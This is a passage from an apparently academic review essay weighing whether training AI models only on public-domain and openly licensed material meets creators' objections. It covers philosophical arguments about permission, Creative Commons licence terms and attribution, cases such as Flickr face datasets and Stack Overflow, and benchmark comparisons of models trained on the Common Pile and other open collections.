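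Several writers share Shoemaker's worry about stretching copyright. In *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025), the legal scholar Carys Craig disputes both that whatever has value must belong to someone and that unauthorised copying is wrong in itself. The philosopher Matthew Silk (2025) warns that vague objections to AI art will lead either to overly broad copyright or to limits on artistic expression. Adam Moore of the University of Washington agrees that a model which picks up someone's "look and feel" breaks no copyright law, but in UW iSchool's *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI* (2026) he takes this as a reason to strengthen intellectual property rights. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes the AI-only right that Shoemaker calls arbitrary, on the grounds that AI systems can process enormous quantities of material. Scale does distinguish a model from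 an art student, but it seems to explain why artists suffer more harm, not why any one of them has a right to refuse.

Shoemaker's case against a new copyright is strong, but it doesn't refute premise 1. People can wrong each other in ways that no property law should forbid, for instance by passing on a secret. Shoemaker treats the complaint in *AI Art is Theft* as essentially about displaced workers and says little about the breach of shared expectations, which is the part relevant to permission. An illustrator could agree that training should stay legal and still think that the company should have asked.

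If Shoemaker is right about where the problem lies, though, open-only training would do little for artists. Shoemaker compares image generators to an invasive plant that crowds out native ones. Native plants also grow in soil that earlier plants made, so the soil is not the problem. On this view, a generator trained only on public-domain art would crowd out artists just as much if it worked as well, and artists would do better to campaign for much larger public funding of the arts.

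### McIntyre's patent-like right and the art gallery

James McIntyre looked for a right that applies to machines but not to people. Bozenhard describes the two arguments in his article *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026).

One argument starts by assuming, for the sake of discussion, that creators have the right Shoemaker feared, which is as broad as a patent and lets them forbid nearly any use of their work. This right would cover human learning too. But people also have a right to freedom of thought, which McIntyre argues typically outweighs the creator's right. A model has no moral status and therefore no such freedom, so the creator's right prevails. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, since creators hold the same right against everyone, and the results differ because people have a competing right that machines lack.

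The argument seems to consider the wrong party's interests, however. Engineers, researchers and users are the ones with an interest in training, not the model, and they do have freedom of thought. A linguist who runs a program over 10,000 novels to see how English has changed is exercising that freedom with the help of a machine. If her freedom covers using the program, McIntyre would have to explain why it doesn't cover training a language model. He could say that a company selling a chatbot is doing business rather than thinking, but then his objection would depend on the company's purpose instead of the model's lack of moral status. McIntyre himself ends up doubting that creators have such a broad right, because of the nature of authorship.

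A patent-like right for creators would have odd consequences for open material. Patents generally last about 20 years, far less than copyright. If the right lasted only that long, everything published before about 2006 would be free for training, including millions of books that open-only training excludes. But an open licence that a photographer wrote or chose with copyright in mind might not give up a separate patent-like right.

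McIntyre prefers his other argument, which does not require creators to own so much. An art gallery may let visitors look at the paintings but forbid them to take photographs, and visitors who object can leave. He argues that a website owner may likewise admit people with ordinary browsers and refuse crawlers that collect material for AI training. This does not restrict anyone's freedom to learn, because anyone can still visit the site and read it.

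Site owners who use robots.txt to turn away AI crawlers already behave like such galleries. The analogy is imperfect because a browser has to download a page to display it, whereas a gallery visitor can see a painting without copying it. The site owner is therefore objecting less to copying than to what a particular copier means to do afterwards. McIntyre can allow for this by exempting whatever technology ordinary browsing needs. Even so, a ban on crawlers wouldn't cover someone who saved pages one at a time with a browser and later trained a model on them.

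Bozenhard's more basic objection is that a gallery's rule on photography belongs to the gallery, whereas McIntyre wants to show that creators have a moral right to restrict the technologies that capture their work. McIntyre replies that creators can bargain with the owners of the sites that display their work. Perhaps a few famous artists can, but most depend on galleries and large platforms for buyers and reputation. Meta trains its AI on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator who dislikes this can leave Instagram and lose her audience, or stay and supply the data. The platform is then like a gallery owner who photographs the work himself and isn't bound by the rules he sets for visitors.

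This objection seems decisive against the gallery argument as support for premise 1. Under the earlier distinction, the gallery argument is about access, and the person wronged when a crawler ignores a site's rules is the site owner. Under this argument, a novelist has no complaint when a company buys her book in a shop and scans it, because the company hasn't entered anyone's gallery, and Reddit's users have no complaint when Reddit sells their posts.

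Training only on open material could still violate the gallery right. A museum may forbid photographs of a Rembrandt even though the painting is not under copyright. By the same reasoning, a developer who ignored a block on an openly licensed encyclopedia would wrong its operator, while a company that trained on copyrighted pictures with the platform's permission would not violate the right at all. The gallery right may well exist, and developers have reason to respect it, but it protects the place where a work is shown rather than the work itself.

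### Responsibility for what one borrows

Bozenhard proposes a different basis for restricting AI training. He argues that people are responsible for what they do with other people's work and AI systems aren't. He calls this "inspirational responsibility" and offers it in reply to McIntyre, who doubts that anyone can identify a morally relevant difference between human and machine learning, since both extract patterns from information.

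Responsibility has a moral side and an aesthetic one. A plagiarist deserves blame for denying another writer credit. James Joyce deserves praise for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, and a writer of fan fiction who adds nothing of interest may deserve mild criticism. Responsible people can also explain themselves, so one can ask a painter why she borrowed a composition and expect reasons. Bozenhard extends this to reading. Someone who reads a book of misogynistic jokes may have to justify it, while nobody would demand a justification from a model whose training data included the same book. He acknowledges that some philosophers think AI systems can be blameworthy, but most do not. He thinks the difference matters because creative life depends on this kind of responsibility, without which people would care less about originality and credit and have less reason to trust each other.

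The obvious reply is that developers can answer for what they train a model on, as a photographer can answer for a photograph. Someone at an AI company decided to include the book of jokes. Bozenhard anticipates this and suggests that so many people might then be responsible that responsibility couldn't be sensibly assigned. But blame is also hard to assign in film studios and newspapers, and nobody concludes that they may not draw on earlier work. A company can credit its sources, explain its choices and be blamed for them, at least when it keeps adequate records.

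The account also doesn't explain why the machine's lack of responsibility would wrong any creator. A program that counts the adjectives in a poem isn't responsible for anything either, yet it doesn't wrong the poet. If training weakens habits of credit and originality, it harms creative life as a whole, and it isn't clear why that should let an individual illustrator forbid it. Bozenhard acknowledges that he has not yet worked out what property right his idea would support.

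The idea that training is objectionable because no responsible person does the learning fits badly with the proposal to train only on open material. Responsibility towards earlier work doesn't seem to end with copyright. A person who publishes a forgotten Victorian poem under her own name is still a plagiarist, although the poem is in the public domain. Copyright also never restricted Joyce's use of Homer, which is Bozenhard's own example of borrowing that earns praise. If the objection holds, it applies to training on the *Odyssey* as well as on last year's novels. An open licence might help, since a living author who grants one could be agreeing to reuse by something that can't answer for itself, but for older works nobody is left to agree. Bozenhard could reply that dead poets have few interests left to respect, and that only living creators should be able to object. That would justify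 training on public-domain work, but it relies on creators' interests and wishes, which were the starting point of the argument from norms.

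## Whether an open licence amounts to consent to AI training

If developers wrong creators by using their work in ways the creators did not agree to when they shared it, an open licence should remove the wrong, because it puts the agreement in writing. Premise 2 is that no permission is missing for public-domain and openly licensed works. This is easier to test on licensed works, because their authors are often alive and can say what they meant.

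### Permission, consent and approval

Suppose a photographer posted a photo on Flickr in 2010 under a CC BY licence, and in 2026 a developer trains an image generator on it. The developer has legal permission if the licence covers the copying. Whether the photographer gave informed consent depends on what she understood when she chose the licence, and on whether she could have imagined anything like an image generator. Whether she approves depends on what she thinks of the generator now.

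Premise 2 can't depend on whether the licensor approves of each use. A poet who lets anyone set her poems to music can't complain when a bad band does it, and nobody could rely on a permission that lapsed whenever the person who gave it was disappointed. Informed consent is a more serious requirement. A surgeon has to explain an operation and its risks beforehand, and a signature from a patient who understood neither counts for little. Everyday permissions require much less, and someone who gives away a bicycle doesn't need to know where the new owner will ride it. People who disagree about open licences and AI mostly disagree about whether a licence is more like consent to surgery or an everyday permission.

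### Consent to any purpose

The plain-language summary of CC BY, Creative Commons' *Attribution 4.0 International* licence, allows people to share and adapt a work "for any purpose, even commercially". The legal text grants everyone an irrevocable right to reproduce, share and adapt the work, and lists no permitted or forbidden purposes. A clause in all Creative Commons 4.0 licences extends the licensed rights to "all media and formats whether now known or hereafter created". Kandpal and colleagues quote an older wording, "hereafter devised", to defend the Common Pile, but concede that an author who chose an open licence may not have had language models in mind.

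The lack of any limit on purpose is a better argument for consent to AI training than the clause about future media. That clause lets someone turn a printed essay into an audiobook, or into a kind of file that nobody has invented yet, but training a model is a new purpose more than a new format. Authors who agree to every purpose know that they can't list them all, and strangers can use the work without guessing what its author would have thought.

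Rick Anderson, the university librarian at Brigham Young University, argues in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seven Questions About CC Signals* (2026) that creators exercised their agency when they chose an irrevocable licence, so it is odd to ask for more agency afterwards. He also denies that AI took the open-access movement by surprise. In 2006 the open-access advocate John Willinsky was already arguing for automated indexing of the scholarly literature, and the campaign group SPARC still promotes software that analyses all published research. *Creative Commons and AI Training*, a post on the technology-law blog TechnoLlama, takes the legal view that developers can train on openly licensed works without asking the licensor.

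Anderson's history shows that experts expected machines to copy open articles. But an index leads readers to an article, whereas a chatbot may answer their question so well that they never open it. Willinsky foresaw the copying but not this use, which now upsets people, and amateur photographers and volunteer encyclopedia editors probably foresaw neither.

### Licences that predate generative AI

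Many open works date from before most people had heard of generative AI. For example, the Ubuntu chat logs in the Common Pile go back to 2004. Someone who asked there about a printer driver in 2005 may have known the channel was public, but is very unlikely to have considered that a company might use the question to build a commercial chatbot.

Even people who know about AI may not be able to decide once and for all whether to consent. In interviews for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), almost all the creative workers thought the technology was not yet good enough to replace them, but many worried about what it would become. They also wanted to know how long a company would keep their work. The study warns that asking for consent only once, at the start, may harm people later. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) also argues that consent to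 generative AI should be more specific than a single yes or no.

Owners who use a version 4.0 Creative Commons licence can later stop distributing a work or offer it on different terms, but the licence they already granted continues until the copyright ends. This rightly protects people who have already relied on the licence. A publisher that has printed a textbook with a CC BY photograph in it, for example, shouldn't have to pulp the book because the photographer changed her mind. But this reason doesn't apply to a developer that first downloads the photograph after she changes her mind, because it hasn't yet relied on the licence. One reader made a legal version of this point in a comment on Anderson's article, arguing that a licence notice is only an offer, which the owner can withdraw from anyone who hasn't acted on it. Creative Commons doesn't accept that view, but a developer could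 still honour a withdrawal voluntarily. The organisation's notes to its licences encourage users to respect a licensor's special requests where reasonable, though the licence doesn't oblige them to.

Some licensors also had little choice. Funders often require CC BY or CC0 for publicly funded research, as Creative Commons acknowledges in a discussion of African-language datasets, so a linguist who refused could lose her grant. Anderson himself makes an exception for people whom others compelled to license their work.

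Despite these objections, an open licence has some value as consent, because it gives a developer good reason to believe that the author accepted reuse by strangers, including for profit, without being asked. That is more than a developer knows about the author of an ordinary blog. But the licence is weak evidence of what the author thinks about AI, and some platforms have started to ask about that separately. Freesound's *New "Generative AI preferences" panel* describes a settings page for people who upload recordings to the sound-sharing site. They can say there, separately from their Creative Commons licence, that they would like only open-source models to train on their sounds, for instance.

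### Weinberg's dilemma

In June 2025, shortly after the release of the Common Pile, Michael Weinberg, who writes about copyright and open licensing, pointed out a difficulty for all such datasets. If training is fair use, developers don't need permission, so the licence on a work makes no legal difference and they could have used any text. If training isn't fair use, they can train lawfully only within the terms of a licence, and nearly every open licence has conditions, so they have to work out how to credit millions of authors. Weinberg didn't conclude that open datasets are pointless, but he worried that people read "openly licensed" as "free of copyright issues".

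The first half of the dilemma does little to weaken the moral argument for open-only training. Premise 1 is that training without permission is wrong even where it is legal. Anyone who accepts this will care about an open licence as a sign of what the author agreed to, whether or not the law requires one.

The attribution condition remains a problem for claims of consent even if training turns out to be fair use. An author who allows a use on condition that she gets credit has not agreed to the same use without credit. A developer might tell authors that they consented by choosing CC BY, then tell a judge that fair use lets it ignore the attribution requirement. Both claims may be legally sound, but the second takes away much of the moral force of the first.

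Legally, the conditions apply less often than Weinberg's summary suggests. According to a Creative Commons primer on AI training, attribution and share-alike apply only when someone publicly shares a work or an adaptation of it. A company that copies a CC BY essay to its own servers and trains on it there has relied on the licence but shared nothing, so it doesn't have to give credit yet. The attribution condition becomes relevant when the company publishes its dataset, releases the model or shows users the model's answers. The noncommercial restriction, by contrast, covers every use that needs permission, from the first copy onwards.

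### Credit in a dataset, a model and an answer

To give credit in a dataset, the compiler mostly needs to store the author's name, a link and the licence beside each document, which Kandpal and colleagues describe as relatively straightforward. Compilers still neglect it. In *Creative Commons Biometrics* (2022), Adam Harvey counted 57,245 pictures of people under Creative Commons licences in COCO, a collection of Flickr photographs that researchers use to train software to recognise objects. More than 99% of those pictures required attribution, and the dataset gave none. Web pages are harder to credit, because a crawler may record only the address, and one page can contain an article by one person, comments by several others and a photograph by somebody else.

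A model has no place for an author's name, because each training document slightly changes the same set of numbers, and afterwards nobody can point to the part that came from a particular essay. Weinberg asks what it would mean to credit the sources of two trillion tokens. The Creative Commons primer suggests linking from the model to its dataset. This takes almost no effort if the developer publishes the dataset, but a list of millions of addresses is of little use to most readers.

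Whether the licence requires even that depends on whether the model is an "adaptation". Version 4.0 defines adapted material as material based on the work in a way that requires permission under copyright. A model that has learned only facts and patterns from an essay is arguably not an adaptation. A model that has memorised the essay may contain a copy, but the only way to find out is to make it produce something substantially similar.

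Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) explains why it is difficult to credit sources for a model's answers. The model doesn't consult its training data when it writes. Nobody can easily measure how much one document among billions influenced a sentence, and the same information often appears in many documents. Answers based on a web search are an exception because the system can link to the pages it fetched, but the model still adds knowledge from training that it can't source. Researchers are working on tracing answers back to training data, but Hollich said in November 2026 that this generally can't be done reliably.

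Anderson imagines a chatbot that draws on 10,000 books by different authors, half of them under CC BY, and asks whether its answer would have to name 5,000 people. A reader replied that CC BY requires credit when someone republishes or adapts a work, but not when they learn something from it and use the idea. Scholars cite each other out of custom and to support their claims, not because copyright obliges them to. If this reply is right, the licence usually doesn't require a chatbot trained on open textbooks to credit their authors when it explains photosynthesis.

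People who share their work openly might reasonably be unhappy with that. Many do so because they expect readers to find them through it, and they chose a licence that seemed to promise this. Weinberg doubts whether attribution is the right tool at such a scale, since lists of credits are already unwieldy in open-source software. A developer that publishes its sources, links to them from the model and cites the pages its system looks up would come reasonably close to what these people asked for. A developer that keeps its dataset secret would not, even if every document in it carried an open licence.

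### What share-alike might require

Share-alike terms exist to stop people from improving open work and then restricting use of the result. Szkalej and Senftleben, legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam who studied how these terms apply to machine learning, note that many commons-based projects rely on them for this purpose. Wikipedia is one such project.

On the most cautious reading of CC BY-SA, a developer that trains on Wikipedia and publicly shares the model or its outputs must put them under the same licence. The same Creative Commons primer presents this as the safe option, even where copyright doesn't require it. A company that lets people use a chatbot but keeps the model on its own servers would be sharing only the outputs. On the narrower legal reading, a model that isn't an adaptation doesn't trigger the share-alike condition, and the company can keep both the model and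 its outputs closed.

The cautious reading also has a technical problem. Only a copyright owner can license a work, and in the United States nobody owns copyright in text that a machine produced without enough human input. ERCIM News, a European computing magazine, also concluded in 2026 that such outputs effectively enter the public domain and can't carry a Creative Commons licence. A developer could write "CC BY-SA" under each answer, but the label would have no legal effect. In the EU, a community might get around this by opting out of commercial data mining, then offering developers a special licence on condition that they pass share-alike terms on to their users by contract.

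Compilers of open datasets have responded to this uncertainty in opposite ways. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) counts share-alike among the restrictions that make a licence risky for training, so it excludes works with that condition. As a result, according to Kandpal and colleagues, its three terabytes consist almost entirely of government documents. The Common Pile accepts CC BY-SA, a share-alike licence, so it includes Wikipedia and Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites.

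If contributors agreed to reuse on the understanding that the results would stay open, whether a developer has their consent depends partly on what it does with their work. The Common Pile team published its data, code and models, which is close to what a Wikipedia editor might have expected. A company that trained a closed model on the same files would have a weaker claim to the editor's consent. Premise 2 treats consent as a property of the works, which isn't quite right for share-alike works.

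### Creative Commons' advice

In September 2026 Creative Commons' *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* announced that a review had hardly changed the organisation's advice, which dated from a time when mostly people reused works. It still advises creators to choose the most flexible licence that meets their goals. According to Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance*, a stricter licence may hinder human readers without stopping AI companies, because many AI uses may fall outside copyright. Creators can be certain that no AI will use their work only if they don't share it.

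The organisation is less sure that a licence expresses what the licensor wants. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) accepts that people often take a licence as permission to train, and that this follows from how the licences work. It adds that the licences were not designed with profit-driven AI on this scale in mind, and that some licensors are comfortable with AI use while others are not. Creative Commons considered rewriting the licences but decided against it, because they deal only with copyright and people can rely on their terms always being the same. Instead, it is developing CC signals, a separate way for creators to state what they expect of AI developers.

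This advice makes it harder to infer consent to AI training from recent licences, even when the person choosing the licence knew about AI. In 2026, a teacher who dislikes AI and follows the guidance may still choose CC BY, because she wants other teachers to use her worksheets and has learned that CC BY-NC wouldn't keep AI companies out. She has given legal permission knowing the consequences. Whether she has consented to training depends on whether accepting something in order to get something else counts as consent. People often accept things this way, such as advertisements in exchange for a free newspaper, though they usually have more control over the arrangement.

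Freesound offers some evidence of how contributors behave once they know about AI. The share of new sounds released there under CC0 fell from 60–65% to 44% in 2024, while the use of CC BY rose. UPF, the Barcelona university behind the site, suggests in *20 years of Freesound, the leading platform for sharing CC licensed sounds* that generative AI may be the reason. CC BY still allows commercial use, so these uploaders seem to have cared more about getting credit than about refusing AI training.

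### Portraits on Flickr

In 2014 a group that included researchers from Yahoo published a list of about 100 million Flickr photos and videos under Creative Commons licences, and described it as "free and legal to use". Other researchers extracted faces from it to build collections such as MegaFace, which held millions of faces and was used in commercial, military and police projects. In March 2019 NBC News revealed that IBM had taken about a million faces from the same list to make facial recognition more accurate.

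Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reported that many of the photographers had never imagined this use. One, whom CBS News identified as West, found her picture of a school friend's family in the dataset. She thought AI would be useful but objected to IBM using her photos without her knowledge. Removing them was awkward because she had to email IBM, which had not disclosed whose photos it had used, according to Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019).

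IBM replied that the project was research and not commercial. The Center for Data Innovation's *Copyright Law Should Not Restrict AI Systems From Using Public Data* (2019) argued that the licences made IBM's use lawful, and that people's dislike of facial recognition didn't show that the company had done anything wrong. This is a fairly strong reply to a photographer who had chosen CC BY, since she had allowed use for any purpose. But Harvey's counts from February 2022 imply that about two-thirds of Flickr's Creative Commons photos were under the more restrictive NC or ND licences, which open-only training would exclude.

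The defence fails for the people in the pictures. West's friend and her family had not licensed anything. Creative Commons licences cover only rights that the licensor has authority to grant, and their text explicitly excludes publicity and privacy rights. Creative Commons' *Use and Fair Use*, a statement from the week of the NBC report, called copyright a poor tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance. Attribution can make the privacy problem worse. Harvey observes that it puts real names next to face data, so a developer may have to choose between breaking the licence and breaking privacy law. A portrait may have the photographer's permission but not the sitter's, so a dataset of openly licensed pictures needs a separate rule about faces.

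### Stack Overflow

Programmers answer each other's questions for free on Stack Overflow. In 2024 the site agreed to supply its archive to OpenAI, and some contributors tried to delete their answers in protest. The site didn't let them, so they replaced the text with protest messages. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* quotes an online comment in which one of them said moderators had undone the changes within an hour and suspended the account for seven days.

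Stack Overflow pointed to its terms, under which contributions are "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow". Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users, as ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reported.

That comparison is weak evidence about consent. Most of the 100 million presumably read answers without ever writing one, and people who keep quiet may be resigned rather than content. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, told the same reporters that many people feel helpless because the only alternative is to stop taking part.

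The contributors had given two permissions, one to the company under its terms of service and one to everybody under CC BY-SA. A developer with no deal could therefore use the answers on the licence's conditions. This gave the protesters a better complaint about those conditions than about permission, which the contributors had already given. Volunteers on the site earn points under their own names, and a good record has helped some of them find jobs. If a chatbot repeats material from their answers without naming them, they lose the recognition that the licence was supposed to secure.

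### Claims that outlast copyright

For a public-domain work, premise 2 means that a developer needs nobody's permission. This is usually right. A novelist who died in 1880 can't be consulted, and her descendants have no better claim than anyone else to control her sentences. People who choose CC0 give up even the right to be credited, although those who did so before generative AI could argue, like other licensors, that they didn't foresee this use.

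Some claims don't depend on copyright, so they remain when it ends. In 1890 Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded members of the Passamaquoddy Tribe of Maine on wax cylinders. The 31 that survive are the oldest known surviving ethnographic field recordings. According to the Maine Secretary of State, Harvard's Peabody Museum gave them to the Library of Congress in the 1970s, and the tribe learned of them only in the 1980s. By then a recording of a funeral ceremony had been open to the public for years. The tribe now has curatorial control, and the Library of Congress displays the recordings with Traditional Knowledge Labels, which show how the tribe wants them credited and used. With one label, the tribe asks users to credit the right person or the tribe. With another, it marks material for educational use.

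The tribe would object to strangers using a funeral ceremony regardless of who owned the copyright in the recording, or whether anyone did. It is also easy to find someone to ask, since the tribe still exists and has said what it wants. A developer that assumed nobody had a claim to the recording because it had no copyright would miss this, even though it could easily read the labels.

Personal records raise a similar problem. The Common Pile includes American court decisions that are in the public domain. A judgment may describe a living person's divorce, illness or injuries, though that person never held copyright in it. Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (2023) points out that privacy rules may protect personal data that copyright doesn't cover. Courts publish their decisions for good reasons, and a developer that trains on them to teach a model legal reasoning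 isn't obviously wronging the parties. But the developer would wrong a witness if the model repeated her medical history to anyone who typed in her name. Removing names and private details before training would solve much of this problem while keeping the legal text.

Leaving material out can also do harm. A scientist commenting on Anderson's article warned that later collections may overlook groups that restrict their data, so that AI systems work less well for them. Speakers of small languages have particular reason to worry about this. But a community can weigh that risk for itself if developers ask, and developers can't infer what it would decide from the expiry of a copyright.

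## What can be built from public-domain and openly licensed material

OpenAI's *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), submitted to a House of Lords committee, contains the best-known rejection of premise 3, which holds that developers can build useful models from open material alone. The company wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" because copyright covers nearly everything people produce, including blog posts, photographs, forum posts, scraps of code and government documents. It said that training only on books and drawings more than a century old "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs today.

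OpenAI's statement about copyrighted materials is literally true, but it does not count against training only on open material, because openly licensed work can also be under copyright. Wikipedia articles, for example, are copyrighted, and their authors have licensed them to everyone. OpenAI did not mention open licences and contrasted copyrighted work only with century-old books, although forum posts, code and government documents make up much of today's open collections. Whether anyone can train a leading model without unlicensed work still needs testing. Premise 3 requires only a useful model, which need not be among the best.

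### The Common Pile

In 2024 nobody had yet used a large, varied open collection to test what could be built from such material. Kandpal and colleagues spent two years assembling one, the Common Pile, and released it in June 2025. Its 7.6 terabytes of text come from 30 sources. Source code accounts for nearly two thirds of the raw total and American patents for about an eighth. The rest includes scientific papers, court decisions, wikis, scanned books, textbooks, Stack Exchange, and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. The team picked about 2,000 YouTube channels by hand because many uploaders put open licences on other people's footage.

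Ordinary web pages were harder to collect. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots of the web for pages with a CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 notice. Many of these pages were not open, because a notice may cover only one photograph in an article. The team therefore checked the 1,000 websites that supplied the most text and kept the 537 whose text was entirely under such a licence. Removing duplicates and poor-quality pages left 58 gigabytes, about 3% of the cleaned collection. The search also missed some open pages, because many authors display their licence only as a picture of the Creative Commons badge.

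Cleaning reduced the whole collection from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8. Most of the loss was code, because the team kept only well-documented files in widely used programming languages. Roughly 460 billion tokens remain, less than a twentieth of the 10 trillion or more that the largest developers report.

Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source separately and used its test results to decide how much of that source to include in the final mixture. The biggest sources were not the best, so patents make up 36% of the cleaned text but only 4% of the mixture, while scientific papers make up about a third of it. To reach a trillion tokens, the team repeated most of the better sources six times.

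### Tests against other collections

To measure the quality of this mixture, Kandpal and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their training text. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 28 billion tokens from one collection. Three of the other collections, KL3M, Common Corpus and the smaller Open License Corpus, were also meant to be open, while the Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb include unlicensed text. The researchers then gave every model seven multiple-choice tests. In the table, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, PIQA covers practical tasks such as household repairs, and MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects.

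| Training text | Meant to be open? | HellaSwag (% correct) | PIQA (% correct) | MMLU (% correct) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Yes | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.3 | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus | Yes | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.5 | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus | Yes | 33.6 | 61.0 | 27.0 | 37.6 |
| Common Pile | Yes | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.5 | 40.8 |
| The Pile | No | 35.8 | 66.8 | 27.8 | 39.6 |
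| OSCAR | No | 40.8 | 69.7 | 27.6 | 40.9 |
| FineWeb | No | 48.2 | 73.4 | 29.1 | 43.7 |

The Common Pile model beat the other three open models on all seven tests. It also had the highest MMLU score of any model and tied with FineWeb's on ARC, a set of school science questions. Kandpal and colleagues suggest this is because the Common Pile contains many scientific papers. The MMLU lead is too small to mean much, though, because every model scored between 26% and 30%, and guessing among the four possible answers scores 25%. FineWeb's lead of about eight points on HellaSwag and PIQA is more meaningful. Other researchers have found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on training data from personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, and the Common Pile contains few of these.

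Open text did worse in a longer version of the experiment. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained models of the same size on 300 billion tokens each and gave them 11 tests. The average score was 0.57 for FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, 0.50 for the Common Pile mixture, and 0.47 for the English part of Common Corpus. Both open collections scored below every curated collection with mixed or unspecified licences at all four model sizes tested. The tie on school science also disappeared, with the FineWeb-Edu model getting 48% of the harder ARC questions right and the Common Pile model 36%.

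*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025), a collection from a team that shares several members with Nezhurina's, nearly closed the gap in the same experiment. It contains 211 billion tokens, with an unusually large share of worked problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning. The model trained on it averaged 0.56. Nearly all of the improvement came from two tests that seem to reward text written as instructions or questions and answers. On the other nine tests, the FineWeb-Edu model led by 0.64 to 0.59.

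MixtureVitae also isn't open in the sense that premise 3 requires. Nguyen and colleagues relied on a fair-use argument to include government websites, and they included other sources that they considered eligible under the EU's text-and-data-mining exception. Open-only training is supposed to make such arguments unnecessary. They also used a great deal of AI-written text, requiring that the models have permissive licences and work from permissively licensed or public-domain material. A model's licence lets people use the model, but it can't give permission on behalf of the people whose writing the model was trained on. Kandpal and colleagues left out AI-written text because it is unsettled whether a developer may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Anyone who accepts premise 1 has a moral reason to do the same, since a developer who trains on such output benefits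 indirectly from the unlicensed copying.

### The Comma models

Kandpal and colleagues next trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile mixture, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. The natural comparisons are Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, released in 2023, which had the same size and token counts. HumanEval, in the table, is a set of short programming problems, and each model had ten attempts at each one.

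| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag (% correct) | MMLU (% correct) | HumanEval (% solved) | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 76.2 | 34.8 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 62.6 | 42.4 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 76.2 | 45.8 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 64.4 | 49.8 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

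The averages support the claim that the Comma models are comparable to Llama 1 and Llama 2, but the programming tests raise Comma's scores a lot. On the nine tests that involve no programming, Llama 1 averaged 59.9 to Comma's 58.9, and Llama 2 averaged 62.1 to Comma's 60.6. Comma does relatively better on programming because programmers have released enormous amounts of code under open licences, while people who write about cooking or football rarely think about licences.

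The longer Comma run also had too little text. Kandpal and colleagues used the same mixture twice, so the model trained on some sources up to 16 times. Repetition usually brings diminishing returns, and they expect a mixture designed for two trillion tokens to do better.

Qwen3 8B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, is slightly larger than the Comma models but was trained on 18 times as many tokens as the longer Comma run. Kandpal and colleagues caution that a comparison across such different budgets isn't reliable. That is fair for judging the quality of the text, but a developer's budget and its choice of text are connected, because a company training on 36 trillion tokens would have to repeat the cleaned Common Pile nearly 80 times.

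Much recent progress has come after pretraining, when a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. This practice requires little text written by other people. Nobody seems to have tried it on a large scale with a model pretrained only on open material, so it is hard to say how much of the gap it would close.

### Other open collections and newer models

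*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) is larger than the Common Pile and very different in content. It contains about two trillion tokens in many languages. Old books and newspapers, mostly library scans, make up 44% of the corpus. Government, legal and financial documents make up another fifth, and web sources such as Wikipedia and Stack Exchange make up less than 4%.

The team trained two small models on this material. The larger, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 0.797 on a multilingual grammar test, almost level with the 0.799 of Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 model. On two tests of everyday reasoning, it did little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, scoring 0.526 and 0.541, while Gemma scored 0.594 and 0.593. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is currently large enough only for small models.

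A larger collection doesn't necessarily produce a better model. KL3M's government documents come to about 1.2 trillion tokens, far more than the cleaned Common Pile, but the model trained on them was the weakest in the controlled test. Large open collections are also hard to find in languages other than English. German Commons, which Lukas Gienapp and colleagues published in 2025, is the largest one devoted to German. It has about 154 billion tokens from 41 sources, a third as many tokens as the cleaned Common Pile has in English.

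The supply is growing, however. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* discusses another source, Harvard's Institutional Books, which has nearly a million public-domain volumes from the university's library, or about 242 billion tokens. Google scanned these books years earlier, and its scans of other libraries' books could add many more.

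The open-only language models of 2026 are small. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile. It did better than other open models of its size but worse than the two Comma models. Though not especially capable, TinyComma is useful as a safe reference for a stronger model trained on unlicensed text. The method keeps the stronger model's output close to what TinyComma would write, which makes the stronger model less likely to reproduce a protected passage.

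*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a family of models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, most of it marked as public domain. It is close to the "interesting experiment" that OpenAI had in mind. Few people would use such a model for everyday tasks, but a historian might well want one trained on no text from after the First World War.

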